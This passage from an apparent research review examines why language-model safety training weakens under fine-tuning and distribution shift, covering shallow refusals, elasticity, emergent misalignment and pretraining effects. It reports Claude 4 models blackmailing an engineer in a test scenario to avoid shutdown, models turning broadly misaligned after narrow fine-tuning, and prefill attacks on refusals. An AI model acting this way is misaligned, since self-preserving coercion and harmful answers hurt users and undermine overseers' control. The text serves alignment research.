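This would also explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training so much. Nearly every example in an instruction dataset starts with a direct answer, so training on it makes the model less likely to open with a refusal. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 95% of the time (log-odds of about 2.9). If training lowers the log-odds by 4, the probability falls to 26%. A model that only learned how to begin a refusal will not stop once it has begun to comply. By contrast, a model with a 2% chance of stopping at each word of a harmful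 answer would stop within 100 words 87% of the time.

Developers can train for this kind of depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that preference training in stages reduced the probability of unsafe words 2.7 times as much as standard preference training, on average, between the 20th and 100th token of an answer. The resulting models also better resisted attackers who supply the beginning of a harmful answer. This does not show that they would resist benign fine-tuning, which can change the later words too.

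A model may still recognise harmful content when its safety behaviour is shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal states still distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones far into the text. The distinction became clearer as the answer grew longer, but it appeared mainly when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn. This fits well with task inference, in which a model may have the relevant information but not use it until something in the text signals that it should.

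Together, these results make suppression the best-supported explanation for the early loss of refusals, but they do not rule out permanent damage from longer fine-tuning. Nobody has established whether refusals follow the two stages that Luo and colleagues found, in which a model first stops using an ability and only later loses it.

### A pull towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers a different explanation, called *elasticity*. It treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. During training, the model learns to compress a very large pretraining dataset and a much smaller alignment dataset. As Li, Tang and colleagues summarise the theory, further fine-tuning damages the model's fit to a dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. With a trillion tokens of pretraining and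 100 million of safety training, the fit to the safety data would suffer 10,000 times as much damage. The model should therefore lose its safety training first and move back towards its pretraining behaviour.

The large gap between SafeLM and its standard counterpart after mathematics training fits this prediction, because a model that drifts back towards a safer base should remain safer. But it fits other explanations equally well. For example, a model trained on more safety data might have deeper refusals or be less ready to comply in the first place.

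A test by Tice and colleagues is evidence against a general pull back toward the base model's behavior. After the usual later stages of training, they fine-tuned their models on almost 1.9 million more harmless conversations (728 million tokens). The models' rates of misaligned choices stayed close to where they were before this extra fine-tuning and did not return to the base models' rates. The models pretrained on stories about well-behaved AI also kept their advantage.

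This test measured choices between two options, not refusals, which may be more fragile. The additional data were also conversations, which may have reinforced the assistant's behaviour. Even so, 728 million tokens should have been enough to reveal a strong effect. How a model changes must depend on what the new data teach as well as on the amount of pretraining data.

### When bad behaviour spreads

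*Emergent misalignment* is harder to explain as forgetting. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it broadly misaligned. The model gave harmful answers to open questions unrelated to programming, on subjects such as power and society. Later studies produced the same effect by fine-tuning Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

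In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

A model that had only forgotten its refusals would comply with harmful requests, but forgetting alone does not predict that it would also give harmful answers to harmless questions. Neither does the idea that safety training affects only the first few words of a response.

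An extended version of task inference can explain the loss of safety training. A model may infer what kind of person or assistant is writing, as well as which task the prompt poses. Suppose, as a rough analogy, that it starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that it should write as a reckless adviser. If each piece of bad advice is ten times as likely to come from a reckless adviser as from a careful one, three pieces bring the odds to even. The change affects every subject on which the two advisers would differ. Training that makes a reckless character more likely would have similar consequences, although fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation.

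Two findings fit this idea. In the study that fine-tuned Llama on financial advice, researchers took a direction for honesty from the original model's internal activity and added it to the misaligned model. The share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%, so the direction still worked after fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activity before narrow fine-tuning partly predicts which test questions will produce misaligned answers afterwards, so the original model influences how the bad behaviour spreads.

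Max Springer and colleagues propose curvature as an alternative explanation. They found that training on bad medical or financial advice moved the weights further along the directions that matter for refusals and made both of their models much more harmful. However, they tested the models only on harmful requests, so their results show that training on bad advice erodes refusals but don't explain why a model would answer harmless questions badly.

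### Would a more stable base model be safer?

No published experiment appears to vary the length of pretraining or the sharpness of the base model and then measure how many refusals survive later fine-tuning. Jacob Springer and colleagues studied the length of pretraining, and Watts and colleagues studied sharpness, but neither group measured refusals. Watts and colleagues also leave reinforcement learning and preference training for later work, although developers often use both in safety training.

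The closest test varies the content of pretraining. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint pretrained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each on 500 million more tokens from a single source, such as ordinary web text, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and criticism of those drafts. All six then went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, and the same preference training for helpfulness.

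After instruction tuning, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the copy with extra web text and by 24.0 points in the copy with safety text. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to teach the copies to find greatest common divisors, the refusal rates fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively. Both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, so the smaller drop in the copy with safety text was not simply because it had changed less.

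The order of the data mattered too. In another test, two models were trained on the same web text and safety text in opposite orders. The model trained on the safety text last lost an average of 20.9 points, compared with 35.9 for the model trained on it first.

This protection has limits. The copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. The advantage fell from 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens to 3.0 at 504 billion, where it was smaller than the variation between runs, and to about 0.5 at 4 trillion. This decline probably reflects the smaller share of safety text rather than the length of pretraining itself, because a window of only 5 million tokens also gave almost no protection at the early checkpoint.

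A base model that is harder to change may not be safer. Safety training is itself a form of fine-tuning, and it has to change what the base model would otherwise do. A flatter model might keep its refusals through later training on mathematics, but it might also keep more of the tendencies that safety training was supposed to remove. This is an inference from separate results, since no one has measured the two effects together.

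Suppose safety training lowers a sensitive model's ASR to 2%, and later fine-tuning raises it to 40%. In a more stable model, the same steps might give 10% and then 15%. The sensitive model would be safer at release but less safe after a customer fine-tuned it. A developer could give the stable model more safety training until its ASR also reached 2%, but this would move its weights further and might weaken its other abilities.

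To test this directly, researchers could pretrain the same model with AdamW and with sharpness-aware minimization, then give both versions safety training until they refuse equally often. They would then fine-tune both on harmless data until they had learned the new task equally well, and compare their refusal rates. This last comparison would be necessary because Lu and colleagues found that models with nearly identical behaviour after instruction tuning can still respond very differently to the next stage.

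### Alignment training under distribution shift

Safety training can also fail without any later fine-tuning, when a model meets a situation unlike those it was trained on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the test the model used software tools on its own, so the test was out-of-distribution (OOD) for the safety training.

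The researchers considered three possible causes of the misbehaviour: rewards that had accidentally encouraged it, a side effect of training for other abilities, and gaps in the safety training that left the model to fall back on expectations from pretraining. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. Further reinforcement learning made the misbehaviour less frequent, which is evidence against the other two causes. The model also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its training may have been partly tied to that name.

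This return to pretraining behavior differs from elasticity because the safety training is still intact but does not generalize to the new situation.

The team then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 30 million | 15 |
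| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3 |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1 |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas while using about 1/28 as much text, even though it involved no tools and the user was the one facing the dilemma. The data's quality was essential. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

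A low misbehaviour score in these scenarios did not show that a model was safer in general. Training on similar dilemmas lowered misbehaviour in the test but not in a broader set of automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. For many image classifiers, better in-distribution accuracy comes with better OOD accuracy. That relationship did not hold here because the training was close to the test, so test results predicted behaviour elsewhere poorly.

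Training on documents had broader effects. In another experiment, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% after training on texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, although the stories did not target such scenarios. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they tested mainly two classes of Anthropic's models, and that their audits cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

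A model's earlier training can also determine how it generalizes from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models adopted different values. The fine-tuning examples were compatible with both sets of values, just as unlabelled images from a new place are compatible with more than one labelling. The earlier documents determined which set each model applied to new cases.
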